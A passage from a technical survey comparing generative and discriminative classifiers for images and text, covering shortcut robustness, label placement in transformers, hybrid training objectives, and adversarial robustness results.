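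On Waterbirds, the diffusion classifier's worst-group accuracy was more than twice that of the best discriminative method. The frequency account, in which noise helps by hiding texture, doesn't explain this result. Noise hides a bird's beak and plumage early but leaves broad areas of colour such as water and forest visible, so under that account the classifier should have relied more on the background.

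Noise could also have helped by making memorisation harder. Fresh noise on every pass would hide many of the details a network could use to remember the few birds on the wrong background. Sudakov and colleagues suggest something similar for FMoW, a satellite dataset with only about 77,000 training images. They think DiT learned more from each image than RandAR because its noise regularises training more strongly, but DiT led by only 1 to 2 points before the shift, so there is little difference to explain. RandAR did much worse with a fixed token order than with random orders, scoring 42.3% rather than 56.3% for the base model and 34.6% rather than 56.7% for the large one. Varying the task from one pass to the next seems to help on small datasets, whether through noise or token order.

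Training the same ResNets on Waterbirds images, noised to the levels a diffusion model uses, would distinguish between these possibilities. If their worst-group accuracy rose to near 79%, noise would explain the result, and a discriminative classifier could get the same benefit with much less compute. If it stayed near 30%, noise augmentation would not explain the largest gain on the benchmark.

Noise may even do harm in fields where texture is the core feature. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) studies such fields and treats low-frequency features as the shortcuts. Tissue slides could be an example, because a hospital's stain tints the whole slide and survives almost any amount of noise, while a little noise hides the fine structure of the cells. This might be why the two DiT classifiers did so badly on slides from a new hospital, although it would not explain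 the 90.8% that Li and colleagues' diffusion model scored. Classifying the slides again using only low noise levels would test the idea without retraining.

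## Classifying text by scoring the text

Image size and diffusion noise cannot affect a classifier that predicts words. Text also makes it easy to compare training objectives, because the label can be a token in the sequence. Moving that token turns a generative classifier into a discriminative one without changing the network.

### Three places for the label

Consider a left-to-right transformer that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. There are three common ways to train it:

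| Layout | Order of tokens | The loss covers | What the network learns | Passes per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label first | Label, then text | The words | Text given the label | One per label |
| Label last | Text, then label | The words and the label | Text, and label given the text | One |
| Label only | Text, then label | The label | Label given the text | One |

Only the label-first layout uses Bayes' rule. Li and colleagues replace the usual opening marker of a sequence with a class token, and choose the class that gives the text the lowest loss. In the label-last layout, the losses add up to −log p(x, y), so the network models the joint distribution, but it classifies with p(y|x). Kasa and colleagues call this layout pseudo-generative.

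Suppose a label-first network gives these invented probabilities to the words of the review "What a waste":

| Word | Label "negative" | Label "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| What | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| a | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| waste | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Product | 0.0003 | 0.000012 |

The word "waste" is 50 times as likely under "negative", and the other two words together are twice as likely under "positive", so the review is 25 times as likely under "negative". With equal class shares, the probability of "negative" is 25/26, or 96%.

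An exact label-last network would also give "negative" a probability of 96% after the word "waste", and its total loss would be the same. With the label first, the loss is 11.70 bits for the words plus 1 bit for the label, if the loss includes the label. With the label last, the loss is 12.65 bits for the words, which the network has to predict without the label, plus 0.06 bits for the label. Both total about 12.7 bits, so the layouts can differ only through imperfect training.

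For a 100-word comment, a label placed first can influence all 100 word predictions, but a label placed last enters only one of the 101 terms in the loss.

### The noisy channel

Scoring the text under each label is an old idea. Claude Shannon's 1948 information theory treats a received message as the output of a noisy channel, and the receiver looks for the original message that best explains it. In classification, the label is the original message and the text is the channel's output. The approach was most successful in machine translation.

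Yogatama, Dyer and colleagues (2017), in *Generative and Discriminative Text Classification with Recurrent Neural Networks*, compared the two approaches using LSTMs, the recurrent networks that were standard for language before transformers. The discriminative network was more accurate on all six full datasets, which had between 115,000 and 1,395,000 training documents. Its lead over the better of two generative versions ranged from 1.4 points on news topics to 6.9 points on Yelp reviews labeled from one to five stars. With 5 to 1,000 examples per class, the generative network with shared parameters did better in almost every case on all but one dataset. Ng and Jordan's pattern therefore also appeared in models without the independence assumption of naive Bayes.

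Yogatama and colleagues also introduced the classes one at a time, without letting the networks return to earlier ones:

| Dataset | Generative, one network per class | Generative, shared network | Discriminative |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, 4 topics | 90.7% | 90.2% | 40.5% |
| Yelp, 5 ratings | 52.7% | 51.4% | 20.0% |
| Yahoo, 10 topics | 70.5% | 68.5% | 10.0% |

The discriminative network learned to predict the newest class, which is right for one in five Yelp reviews and one in ten Yahoo questions. Using a separate generative network for each class avoids this problem because training on a new class doesn't change the earlier networks. The shared generative network had a different advantage, since it had already trained on all the documents without their labels, including those from classes still to come. Yogatama and colleagues present the results as robustness to distribution shift,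 but the shift consists of new classes, and the experiment includes no spurious features.

Their generative networks were also slower to train, taking about two hours on the smallest dataset and two days on the largest, compared with 20 minutes and six hours for the discriminative network.

### Prompting a language model in reverse

*Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification* (Min, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to GPT-2 Large, a pretrained language model, without retraining its main weights. The usual direct method gives the model a review, such as "A three-hour cinema master class", and compares the probabilities of "It was great" and "It was terrible" as the next words. The channel method gives the model each of those phrases separately and compares the probability of the review after each one.

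The table gives averages over eleven datasets, and every row except the top one uses 16 labelled examples. Worst-case accuracy is the lowest result over different wordings of the labels and different random draws, and is unrelated to worst-group accuracy. In the two prompting rows, the direct method corrects for the model's prior bias towards certain labels.

| Method | Direct, average / worst case | Channel, average / worst case |
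|---|---|---|
| No examples | 50.5% / 43.6% | 52.0% / 47.0% |
| Examples in the prompt, best variant | 55.8% / 43.6% | 58.9% / 50.8% |
| Learned prompt | 48.4% / 29.5% | 61.7% / 53.0% |
| Retrained output layer | 57.7% / 47.1% | not applicable |

The channel method's main advantage was consistency. The direct methods often had higher best-case accuracy, but they varied much more. The advantage also shrank with more data. On the four datasets where Min and colleagues varied the number of examples, retraining the output layer outperformed the channel method at 64 examples, and both direct tuning methods outperformed it on the full training sets.

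The channel method was also insensitive to the mix of labels among the training examples. When all 16 film reviews had the same label, every tuned direct method scored about 50% on a two-class test, while the channel method with a learned prompt scored 85.5%. One reason is that Min and colleagues treated all classes as equally common, so the class shares in the examples did not affect the score. A discriminative classifier can get some of this robustness by balancing the classes. The mix of labels also matters a great deal on CivilComments.

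People who ask a chatbot to categorise a text use the direct method, in which the model predicts the label from the text. Li and colleagues suggest trying the reverse, scoring the text given each possible answer, for sentiment analysis, code completion and reasoning. However, results from GPT-2, a 2019 model, may not carry over to models trained to follow instructions.

### Five kinds of transformer

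Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, compared five text classifiers on nine datasets of news, reviews and social media posts. They trained every model from random weights, with three random seeds per setting:

- **Encoder:** looks at all the words at once and predicts the label. This is the discriminative baseline.
- **Label-first autoregressive model:** scores the text once per label.
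- **Label-last autoregressive model:** predicts the label after the text.
- **Masked language model:** learns to fill in hidden words, then fills in the blank in "The label is ___".
- **Discrete diffusion model:** learns to restore a text whose words gradually turn into blanks, then restores the hidden label.

They group the last four as generative, but only the label-first model scores the text under each label. The masked and diffusion models predict the label from the text, so their results are weak evidence about classifying by Bayes' rule.

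The best model, as measured by weighted F1, depended on network size as well as the amount of data. Weighted F1 combines precision and recall for each class and weights the classes by how common they are.

| Network | Few training examples | Full training set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | All close to guessing | Encoder best |
| 6 layers | Diffusion best | Encoder ahead of diffusion |
| 12 layers | Label-first and diffusion ahead of the encoder | Masked model best |

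With few examples, the label-first model generally did better than the label-last model and varied less between runs, though the label-last model did better with the full training sets. A generative advantage on small samples appears again, but only in networks large enough to learn to model text.

Kasa and colleagues then damaged the test texts, either dropping random words or replacing them with random ones, and recorded how much damage it took to lower the weighted F1 by 10%. These are the averages for models trained on the full datasets:

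| Damage | Layers | Encoder | Label first | Label last | Masked | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped words | 6 | 47.8% | 46.7% | 51.1% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| Dropped words | 12 | 51.1% | 37.8% | 46.7% | 34.4% | 54.4% |
| Replaced words | 6 | 37.8% | 30.0% | 21.1% | 32.2% | 34.4% |
| Replaced words | 12 | 32.2% | 28.9% | 22.2% | 31.1% | 35.6% |

The label-first model tolerated less damage than the encoder in all four rows. A random word is improbable under every label, but it also changes the predictions of later words, and those changes may differ between labels. The label-last model did worst with replaced words. Kasa and colleagues suggest that this is because it has to base its answer on the corrupted text, while the label-first model starts from a clean label. The diffusion model was the most robust in three rows, probably because it is trained to repair damaged text.

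They also measured calibration, which is how closely the predicted probabilities match the share of correct answers. On film reviews with five ratings, the encoder was well calibrated at every sample size, but the masked model was well calibrated only with plenty of data. With 12 layers and few examples, the label-first model was better calibrated than the label-last one on seven of the nine datasets. Larger networks were no better calibrated than smaller ones.

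The five models were not all trained for the same number of passes through the data. The encoder made 30, the masked model 200 and the autoregressive models up to 100 with early stopping. None of these tests broke a correlation between a spurious feature and the label, so they don't show whether a generative text classifier avoids shortcuts.

### Opposite results on CivilComments

CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled toxic or not, does allow such a test. The standard scoring, described in *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021), uses 16 groups, one for each pairing of eight demographic identities with a toxic or non-toxic label. A classifier that treats the mention of an identity as a sign of toxicity will do badly on non-toxic comments that mention it.

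Li and colleagues trained one autoregressive architecture in all three layouts, which makes this their best-controlled comparison. The encoders are the discriminative baselines from their main benchmark:

| Classifier | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| Label last | 91.7% | 35.4% |
| Label first | 79.8% | 61.4% |
| Encoder, ordinary training | 90.6% | 53.3% |
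| Encoder, balanced classes | 90.1% | 58.1% |

Putting the label first raised worst-group accuracy by 26 points and lowered average accuracy by 12 compared with either of the other layouts. The 26-point gain overstates the practical advantage because the label-only network is a weak discriminative classifier. Its worst-group accuracy was 18 points below that of an ordinary encoder and 22 below that of an encoder with balanced classes.

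In 2026, Kasa and colleagues compared GPT-2 with BERT, a widely used encoder, in three sizes trained from scratch and one pretrained version. Each cell gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy:

| Classifier | Small | Medium | Large | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, label only | 91.6% / 38.1% | 91.7% / 43.3% | 91.9% / 42.2% | 93.0% / 44.8% |
| GPT-2, label first | 88.6% / 0.0% | 89.7% / 27.1% | 90.0% / 36.7% | 88.3% / 32.8% |
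| GPT-2, label last | 89.3% / 3.8% | 91.6% / 52.9% | 92.1% / 54.0% | 92.5% / 40.6% |
| Masked model, label last | 88.6% / 0.0% | 92.3% / 48.3% | 92.1% / 44.2% | 92.5% / 50.0% |

The label-first model had lower worst-group accuracy than BERT at every size. BERT and GPT-2 differ in architecture as well as objective, so the comparison between the two GPT-2 rows is more informative. The label-last GPT-2 had higher worst-group accuracy than the label-first GPT-2, by 26 points at medium size and 17 at large size. Li and colleagues found a 26-point difference in favor of label first. The label-last GPT-2 also beat BERT at medium and large size, but not when small or pretrained.

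### Why the two studies disagree

The label-first classifiers in the two studies make different kinds of mistakes. Li and colleagues' version averages 79.8% accuracy, and Kasa and colleagues' versions are between 88% and 90%.

The two small models with a worst-group accuracy of zero both have an accuracy of about 88.6% and a weighted F1 of about 0.833. A classifier that always answers "not toxic" would get the same scores on a test set where that share of comments is not toxic, so this must be the share in the test set. The two models had therefore learned nothing useful about toxicity, rather than a shortcut about demographic groups, and the zero is their accuracy on toxic comments.

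Li and colleagues' classifier, by contrast, is less accurate on average than one that never flags anything. If their test comments have the same mix and the classifier catches between 60% and 100% of the toxic ones, it must wrongly flag between 18% and 23% of the harmless ones. The label-only network is 91.4% accurate, so it can wrongly flag at most 10% of the harmless comments. A moderation team might reject the label-first classifier for its wrongly flagged comments alone.

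Unequal class frequencies probably explain some of this. Choosing the class with the lowest loss on the text, as Li and colleagues describe, assumes the classes are equally common, but harmless comments are about 7.8 times as common as toxic ones. A comment whose words are four times as likely under "toxic" as under "harmless" then gets an 80% probability of being toxic, instead of the 34% it would get with the actual class frequencies.

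Kasa and colleagues also state that they assume equal class shares, but their formula sums over the whole sequence, including the label. If the network predicts the label token too, the score still depends on the class shares in the training data. The small model's constant answer fits this, since a model that had learned little about toxicity and assumed equal shares would be expected to give mixed answers. The constant answer could also result from how they chose checkpoints.

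The studies differ in several other ways:

| | Li and colleagues | Kasa and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Label-first model | Llama-style, 42 million parameters | GPT-2, 3 to 137 million parameters |
| Starting weights | Random | Random, plus one pretrained version |
| Groups | Identity and toxicity | Identity and toxicity |
| Criterion for choosing a model | Class-balanced accuracy | Weighted F1 |
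| Training settings | Several values tried | One learning rate and batch size |
| Random seeds for the text models | Not the focus, separate runs across settings | One |

The criterion for choosing between models may matter most. Class-balanced accuracy gives toxic comments half of the total weight, while weighted F1 gives them about 11%. A classifier that always answers "not toxic" therefore gets only 50% class-balanced accuracy but a weighted F1 of 0.833. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, found that group labels are much more valuable for choosing between models than for training them. Neither team used group labels to choose models, so the choice of substitute could easily favour one kind of classifier.

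A discriminative classifier trained on balanced classes is also a strong baseline. Koh and colleagues sampled toxic and non-toxic comments equally in training and reached 69.2% worst-group accuracy and 89.8% average accuracy, both higher than for Li and colleagues' label-first model. The comparison isn't matched, because Koh and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained network, but their result leaves little practical reason to prefer the generative classifier on this dataset.

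Differences of a few points are also hard to interpret from a single run. When Koh and colleagues balanced the losses of the two classes in a related experiment, the worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.8 points on the test comments and 3.8 on the validation comments. The 26-point differences are too large to be explained by variation between runs.

Both teams could check the effect of class shares without training anything new. They could add a constant to the log-odds of each finished classifier, vary it, and plot worst-group accuracy against average accuracy. If the label-only network also reached about 61% on the worst group once it flagged as many comments as the label-first one, the threshold would explain Li and colleagues' result. If the label-first curve stayed higher throughout, the advantage would come from what the model had learned about the text.

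### Film reviews in two styles

Kasa and colleagues also built a shortcut into SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. They had the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrite each sentence in Gen Z slang or Shakespearean English while keeping its sentiment. The split between styles ranged from 50/50, where style is uninformative, to 90/10, with uneven splits favouring slang for positive sentences and Shakespearean English for negative ones. The groups are the four combinations of sentiment and style.

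At 90/10, the label-first GPT-2 had a worst-group accuracy near zero, compared with about 27% for BERT, though both had an overall accuracy of about 90%. GPT-2 did worse than BERT on the worst group at every correlation strength, and the gap widened as the correlation grew.

The overall accuracy must come from sentences with the same mix as the training data, although Kasa and colleagues describe test sentences with randomly assigned styles. With random styles, the four groups would be about equally large, so a classifier that got one of them entirely wrong couldn't score above about 75%. On a 90/10 mix, a classifier that looks only at style gets 90% overall and 0% on both groups that break the pattern. GPT-2's results are therefore about what relying only on style would produce.

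An exact classifier would count the style only once, because after the opening words have revealed it, the later "doth" and "'tis" are about equally likely under either label. At 90/10, with equally common classes, Shakespearean style multiplies the odds of "negative" by 9. A sentence whose content is 25 times as likely under "positive" would still be classified as positive, with odds of 25 to 9.

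A label-first model that has not fully learned this will count the style again with every word. Three words that each favour "negative" by a factor of 9 multiply the odds by 729, which outweighs the sentiment. Naive Bayes makes the same error when its features depend on one another. A transformer can avoid it because it predicts each word from the earlier ones, but small errors over a whole sentence can have the same effect. BERT doesn't add up evidence word by word, but its 27% is also far below what the sentiment should allow.

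This explanation is untested, but the label-first model's scores could confirm it. One would add up the log-odds word by word for a positive sentence in Shakespearean style. If the model handles the style correctly, the evidence for "negative" should rise over the first few words and then level off near log 9 (about 2.2), apart from the effect of the sentiment. If the evidence keeps rising throughout the sentence, the model is counting the same style many times.

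## Models trained on both objectives

Some researchers train one model on both generative and discriminative objectives so that each objective can correct the other's errors. A generative classifier can count the same evidence many times, and a discriminative one can stop learning once a shortcut fits the labels.

### Two linked copies of the parameters

Lasserre, Bishop and Minka set out a general way to do this in 2006, in *Principled Hybrids of Generative and Discriminative Models*. They take a generative model and give it two copies of its parameters. One copy, θ, predicts the label from the input, and the other, θ̃, describes the inputs:

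p(x, y | θ, θ̃) = p(y|x, θ) · p(x|θ̃)

A prior links the two copies of the parameters, θ and θ̃, for example through the penalty ‖θ − θ̃‖² / (2τ²). As τ approaches zero, the copies are forced to be equal, and the product p(y|x, θ) p(x|θ̃) becomes p(x, y|θ), which is ordinary generative training. If τ is very large, the copies are effectively independent, and θ learns only from the labels, as in a discriminative classifier. Values in between give a hybrid. Unlabeled inputs can also help, because they affect θ̃ and the penalty pulls θ toward θ̃.

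The link between the two copies of the parameters, θ and θ̃, matters most when the generative model is wrong. On Li, Kumar and Pathak's artificial data, LDA gave the spurious feature log-odds of 4.44 instead of the correct 2.20, because it treated a two-valued feature as Gaussian. With separate copies, θ could give the correct 2.20 while θ̃ kept the badly fitting Gaussian. A tight link would pull θ back towards 4.44. This bias is harmful when there are plenty of labels, but it can be worth accepting when there are few and an estimate from them alone would be very noisy.

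### Reading a classifier as a joint distribution

Grathwohl, Wang and colleagues showed in 2019 that an ordinary classifier can serve as a joint model without a second copy of its parameters. A neural classifier computes a number for each class, the logit f_y(x), and turns the logits into probabilities:

p(y|x) = exp(f_y(x)) / Σ_k exp(f_k(x))

The joint energy-based model, or JEM, treats each logit as the logarithm of a joint probability, up to a constant:

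log p(x, y) = f_y(x) − log Z

Summing over the classes gives a distribution over inputs:

p(x) = Σ_y exp(f_y(x)) / Z

Dividing p(x, y) by p(x) cancels the normalizing constant Z and gives the usual classifier. A joint energy-based model (JEM) also uses the overall level of the logits, which ordinary classifier training ignores. An image with logits of 3 and 1 and an image with logits of 13 and 11 both have an 88% probability of belonging to the first class, but under a JEM the second image is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as probable as the first.

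Training maximises log p(y|x) + log p(x). For a training image with label y, the first term raises the logit of y in proportion to 1 − p(y|x) and lowers the logit of every other class k in proportion to p(k|x). The second term raises the logit of every class k, including y, in proportion to p(k|x). Together they raise the logit of y with constant strength and have no net effect on the others, so the factor 1 − p(y|x), which causes gradient starvation, disappears.

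The second term alone would not help with shortcuts, because it strengthens the network's existing predictions. If the network gives the cow on sand a 0.68 probability of being a camel, this term pushes the "camel" logit up about twice as hard as the "cow" logit. The constant push does not prove that the model is still learning, because an opposite push from the model's own samples can cancel it before the model has given the core feature its proper weight.

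### Why sampling makes training unstable

That opposite push is needed because of Z, which sums over all classes and all possible images. Nobody can compute Z for images, but its gradient is an average over images drawn from the model, so the model has to generate images during training.

Chang Ortega and colleagues describe the usual method, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. It defines the energy of an image as E(x) = −log Σ_y exp(f_y(x)), so that probable images have low energy, and repeatedly moves an image downhill with some added noise:

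x_{t+1} = x_t − (η/2) · ∇E(x_t) + noise of variance η

Each training update lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of generated ones. According to *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026), the original JEM took about 20 sampling steps per update and kept earlier samples in a buffer to continue from. Every step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so sampling accounts for most of the computation.

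Twenty steps of Langevin sampling may not reach the images to which the model assigns high probability. The push that lowers the energy of real images and the push that raises the energy of generated ones then fail to balance, and nothing in the loss limits how far the energies can drift. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training*, add that batch normalization worsens this instability, because it rescales a network's activations using averages over the current batch, and those averages shift as the generated images change. Earlier JEMs that relied on Langevin sampling did not go beyond images of about 32 × 32 pixels.

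Yin and colleagues replace the unstable part of training in their method, dual adversarial training (DAT). They start from unrelated images, take up to 110 steps that lower the energy, and train the network to distinguish the results from real images. The loss for a real image x is −log s(−E(x)), where E(x) is its energy and s is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When −E(x) reaches 10, the gradient of this loss with respect to the energy is about 0.00005 of its maximum, so the energies cannot diverge.

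DAT trains stably, but it does not learn the density of real images. Yin and colleagues show that at the optimum E(x) is 0 for every image that can occur, and the logits equal log p(y|x). The model can therefore separate real images from others, but it gives common and rare kinds of photograph the same density. By Bayes' rule, its p(x|y) is proportional to p(y|x)/p(y), so it contains no information about the class beyond what an exact discriminative classifier has. DAT can generate good pictures, but it should not be treated as a test of whether modelling p(x|y) helps.

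### Giving the class more weight

Other hybrids keep the full likelihood and count the class more heavily:

log p(x) + β · log p(y|x)

With β = 1, this is the ordinary joint likelihood, in which the class accounts for a few bits out of thousands. Ardizzone and colleagues trained normalizing flows with a weight of this kind in 2020. They derived it from the information bottleneck, a principle for keeping the information a representation carries about the label and discarding the rest. Mackowiak and colleagues used the same design in 2021 to explain decisions and detect unfamiliar images.

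The weight β on the classification term may have to be large. Adding this term to PixelCNN++ lowered the log-likelihood by about 890 bits per image in Fetaya and colleagues' work. If the resulting classifier gained 3.3 bits on the class term, it would score better on the weighted objective only for β above roughly 270. Chen and colleagues note that such terms improve accuracy but worsen image generation. They also tested a flow of this type, trained with β = 1, on their 100 ImageNet classes. Its accuracy was 51.1% on ordinary photographs and 14.6% on sketches, compared with 88.4% and 43.8% for ResNet-18. A larger β would probably have given higher accuracy, so these figures apply only to β = 1.

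The energy-based models of Chang Ortega and colleagues also need a correction for scale. Their mixing weight α runs from 0 (purely discriminative) to 1 (purely generative), and they rescale the generative term so that its gradient is as long as the discriminative one:

α · (‖∇L_D‖ / ‖∇L_G‖) · L_G + (1 − α) · L_D

Here L_D and L_G are the averages of log p(y|x) and log p(x). Without the rescaling, the lengths can differ by orders of magnitude, so α has little meaning.

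The team used eleven models trained this way to revisit an earlier finding that a generative network predicted people's judgements of gloss better than a ResNet did. With the architecture held fixed, the purely discriminative model predicted these judgements better than the purely generative one, and an equal mixture beat both earlier networks. Across six comparisons with people, the best α lay between 0.3 and 0.8. Because the team picked the best mixture separately for each comparison, mixtures were likely to show some advantage. None of the six comparisons involved a spurious correlation.

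### Contrasting right and wrong labels

A-VARC+, the image classifier of Chen and colleagues, gets its class signal from fine-tuning. The method, condition contrastive alignment, comes from Huayu Chen and others, who designed it for image generation. It keeps a frozen copy p_φ of the pretrained model and trains p_θ on each image with its true label y and a wrong label y⁻:

loss = −log s(β · log [p_θ(x|y) / p_φ(x|y)]) − λ · log s(−β · log [p_θ(x|y⁻) / p_φ(x|y⁻)])

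At the start, both ratios are 1 and each logarithm is 0.69. If the model makes a heron photograph twice as likely under "heron" and half as likely under "goose", both logarithms fall to 0.41 (with β = 1). The loss rewards changes relative to the frozen model and does not directly compare the photograph's likelihoods under the two labels.

The fine-tuning needs no extra computation at test time. These are the results on 100 ImageNet classes (113 for ObjectNet) without the averaging over perturbed images that A-VARC+ also uses:

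| Test images | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 83.3% | 88.7% |
| ImageNetV2, newer photographs | 71.9% | 80.3% |
| ImageNet-R, renditions | 30.6% | 34.5% |
| ObjectNet, unusual views | 19.5% | 25.8% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 36.0% | 34.8% |
| ImageNet-A, difficult photographs | 10.3% | 9.9% |

Accuracy rose on four datasets and barely changed on sketches and ImageNet-A. Chen and colleagues attribute the gain to the model concentrating on the object, but their measurements are mixed. They ranked tokens by how strongly each indicated the label, then added or removed them in order. After fine-tuning, adding the top tokens recovered the right answer faster (a score of 0.944, up from 0.845), but removing them reduced its probability less (0.605, up from 0.346, where lower is better). The second result suggests that the fine-tuned model finds evidence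 for the label in more places, or is simply more confident.

### Hybrids on the full set of classes

*Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification* includes both A-VARC+ and DAT in its comparison on all 1,000 classes:

| Classifier | Ordinary photographs | ImageNet-R | Sketches | Gaussian noise | JPEG compression | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAR, large | 65.6% | 25.5% | 17.7% | 13.7% | 39.0% | 8.3% |
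| A-VARC+, large | 71.7% | 27.7% | 17.5% | 16.1% | 39.1% | 7.2% |
| DAT | 76.4% | 37.9% | 36.4% | 56.9% | 70.9% | 3.4% |
| DiT, large | 77.1% | 39.3% | 36.1% | 46.7% | 64.2% | 13.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 41.3% | 30.8% | 44.3% | 64.6% | 6.1% |

A-VARC+ gained 6.1 points over plain VAR on ordinary photographs. Based on the line through the five ResNets, a gain of that size would come with about 5 more points on renditions and 6 on sketches. A-VARC+ gained only 2.2 points on renditions and lost 0.2 on sketches, so its effective robustness fell. At the extra-large size, A-VARC+ was 5.1% accurate under Gaussian noise, against 14.6% for plain VAR. Averaging over token orders helped RandAR on both renditions and sketches, but training VAR to separate the training classes more strongly mostly did not help it on those images.

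DAT lies on the ResNet line for renditions and about 9 points above it for sketches, much like DiT. Its lead over DiT under noise and compression probably comes from adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to mislead it. Yin and colleagues report that DAT withstands corruptions about as well as networks that had only adversarial training.

DAT scores 3.4% on ImageNet-A, compared with 13.3% for DiT and between 0% and 6.1% for the five ResNets. ImageNet-A was designed to be hard for ResNets, and DAT is the only large model compared that has a convolutional backbone (ConvNeXt-L), so its architecture may explain part of the gap with DiT. The comparison does not include an ordinarily trained ConvNeXt-L, which would show how much of DAT's low score comes from its architecture and how much from its training.

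Representation alignment (REPA) trains a diffusion model to also match the internal features of a large self-supervised image network. It raised the accuracy of SiT, a diffusion model, from 69.7% to 73.3% on ordinary photographs, from 22.3% to 26.2% on sketches and from 10.4% to 16.9% on ImageNet-A. The self-supervised network learned from a large collection of images, so extra data may explain the gains. A related variant, REG, cut SiT's accuracy on ordinary photographs to 45.1%.

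Sudakov and colleagues did not test A-VARC+ and DAT on CelebA, Camelyon17 or FMoW, so their results on these datasets don't show whether a hybrid avoids a known shortcut. The label-last text model of Li, Kumar and Pathak gives some reason to doubt that it would, because that model also combined p(x) with p(y|x) and showed no gain on the worst group.

### Adapting a classifier to each test picture

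The two objectives can also meet after training. Prabhudesai, Ke and colleagues proposed this in 2023 in *Diffusion-TTA*, where a diffusion model corrects a discriminative classifier one unlabelled test image at a time:

1. The classifier gives the image a probability for each class.
2. These probabilities weight the class descriptions, and their average becomes the condition for the diffusion model.
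3. The diffusion model predicts the noise added to the image under this condition.
4. The prediction error flows back through the probabilities and adjusts the classifier's weights.

The classifier's predictions shift towards the classes that make the image easiest to denoise. Gains were reported for several kinds of image classifier and for networks that segment images or estimate depth.

The feedback helps only if the diffusion model's likelihoods favour the right class. A diffusion model that had learned the cow and camel photographs exactly would push a correct classifier towards "camel" for the cow on sand. A diffusion model trained on broader data, with more cows on beaches, could push it towards "cow", but that benefit would come from the data. It would be worth comparing this adaptation with classifying directly with the same diffusion model on images with a planted shortcut, since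 both methods depend on the same likelihoods.

Chang Ortega and colleagues applied Langevin steps to test images. These steps change the image rather than the network, so they can remove evidence along with misleading texture.

### Adversarial changes are a different problem

Research on generative classifiers has often treated robustness to adversarial attacks and robustness to natural shifts as the same thing. An adversarial attack searches for the worst change within a small distance of an image. A natural shift replaces the images with others that may be far from the originals and are not chosen to fool the model.

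A standard attack on ImageNet limits the total length of the change to 3, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 picture, that is about 0.008 per value, or 2 of the 255 brightness levels. Moving a cow from grass to sand changes much of the picture by far more, so accuracy under attack does not guarantee accuracy on new backgrounds. DAT, for example, reached 56.4% under attack in Yin and colleagues' test but 3.4% on ImageNet-A in the other comparison.

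Yin and colleagues' results also show how much the generative objective adds to adversarial robustness. Each pair below uses the same architecture. Accuracy under attack is measured with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, and image quality with Fréchet inception distance, where lower is better.

| Data and network | Training | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
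| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | Adversarial only | 92.43% | 75.73% | 28.41 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | DAT, 40 steps | 91.92% | 75.75% | 9.12 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Adversarial only | 64.91% | 39.96% | 15.12 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | DAT, 15 steps | 61.31% | 39.96% | 6.87 |
| ImageNet, WRN-50-4 | Adversarial only | 71.25% | 45.86% | 37.33 |
| ImageNet, WRN-50-4 | DAT, 30 steps | 64.45% | 45.84% | 6.23 |

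Adding the generative loss improved the generated images and left accuracy under attack unchanged, but lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.5 to 7 points. With more sampling steps, the images improved further and both kinds of accuracy fell. ConvNeXt-L's accuracy under attack did rise, from 33.38% to 56.40%, but mostly because its starting network had been trained against a different kind of attack, one that limits the change to each pixel.

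Under attack, the original JEM, which has a generative term and no adversarial training, reached 40.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and EGC, a hybrid that builds its energy model from diffusion, reached 13.56% on ImageNet. Modelling the inputs may improve robustness compared with ordinary training, but in these tests it was far less effective than adversarial training.

### From handwritten digits to diffusion classifiers

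In early work, Schott and colleagues found that a generative classifier built from variational autoencoders was more robust to adversarial attacks than discriminative networks on handwritten digits, and *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* supported the finding. But digits were a favourable case. Fetaya and colleagues later tested their own generative classifier with an attack that failed on every digit and succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image.

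Huanran Chen, Yinpeng Dong and others returned to the question with diffusion classifiers in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (2023). One reason to expect these classifiers to be robust is that they add noise to the image, which weakens an attack but doesn't hide it. On CIFAR-10, attackers may usually change each of an image's 3,072 values by up to 8 of the 255 levels. When image and noise are mixed in equal parts, the noise in each value has a standard deviation about 16 times the largest allowed change. But an attacker can coordinate the changes across all the values, and their combined length is then about 3.5 times the standard deviation of the noise in that direction.

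The same group's *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (2024) obtained robustness guarantees through randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a share p of the copies receives that answer, no change to the image shorter than σ · Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, this length is 0.64. The guarantee holds against any method of attack, but it covers only small changes.

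Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, give reasons for caution about defences that rely on randomness. RobustBench, the main public ranking, excludes methods that use random numbers or optimisation at test time, because attacks designed for them have often broken them. An attack designed for a randomised defence averages its gradient over many random draws. Diffusion purification, which adds noise to an image and removes it again before classification, has proved vulnerable to adapted attacks. Certified defences often need a lot of computation at test time or are less accurate under actual attacks than adversarially trained networks. Diffusion classifiers are too slow for a full test on ImageNet.

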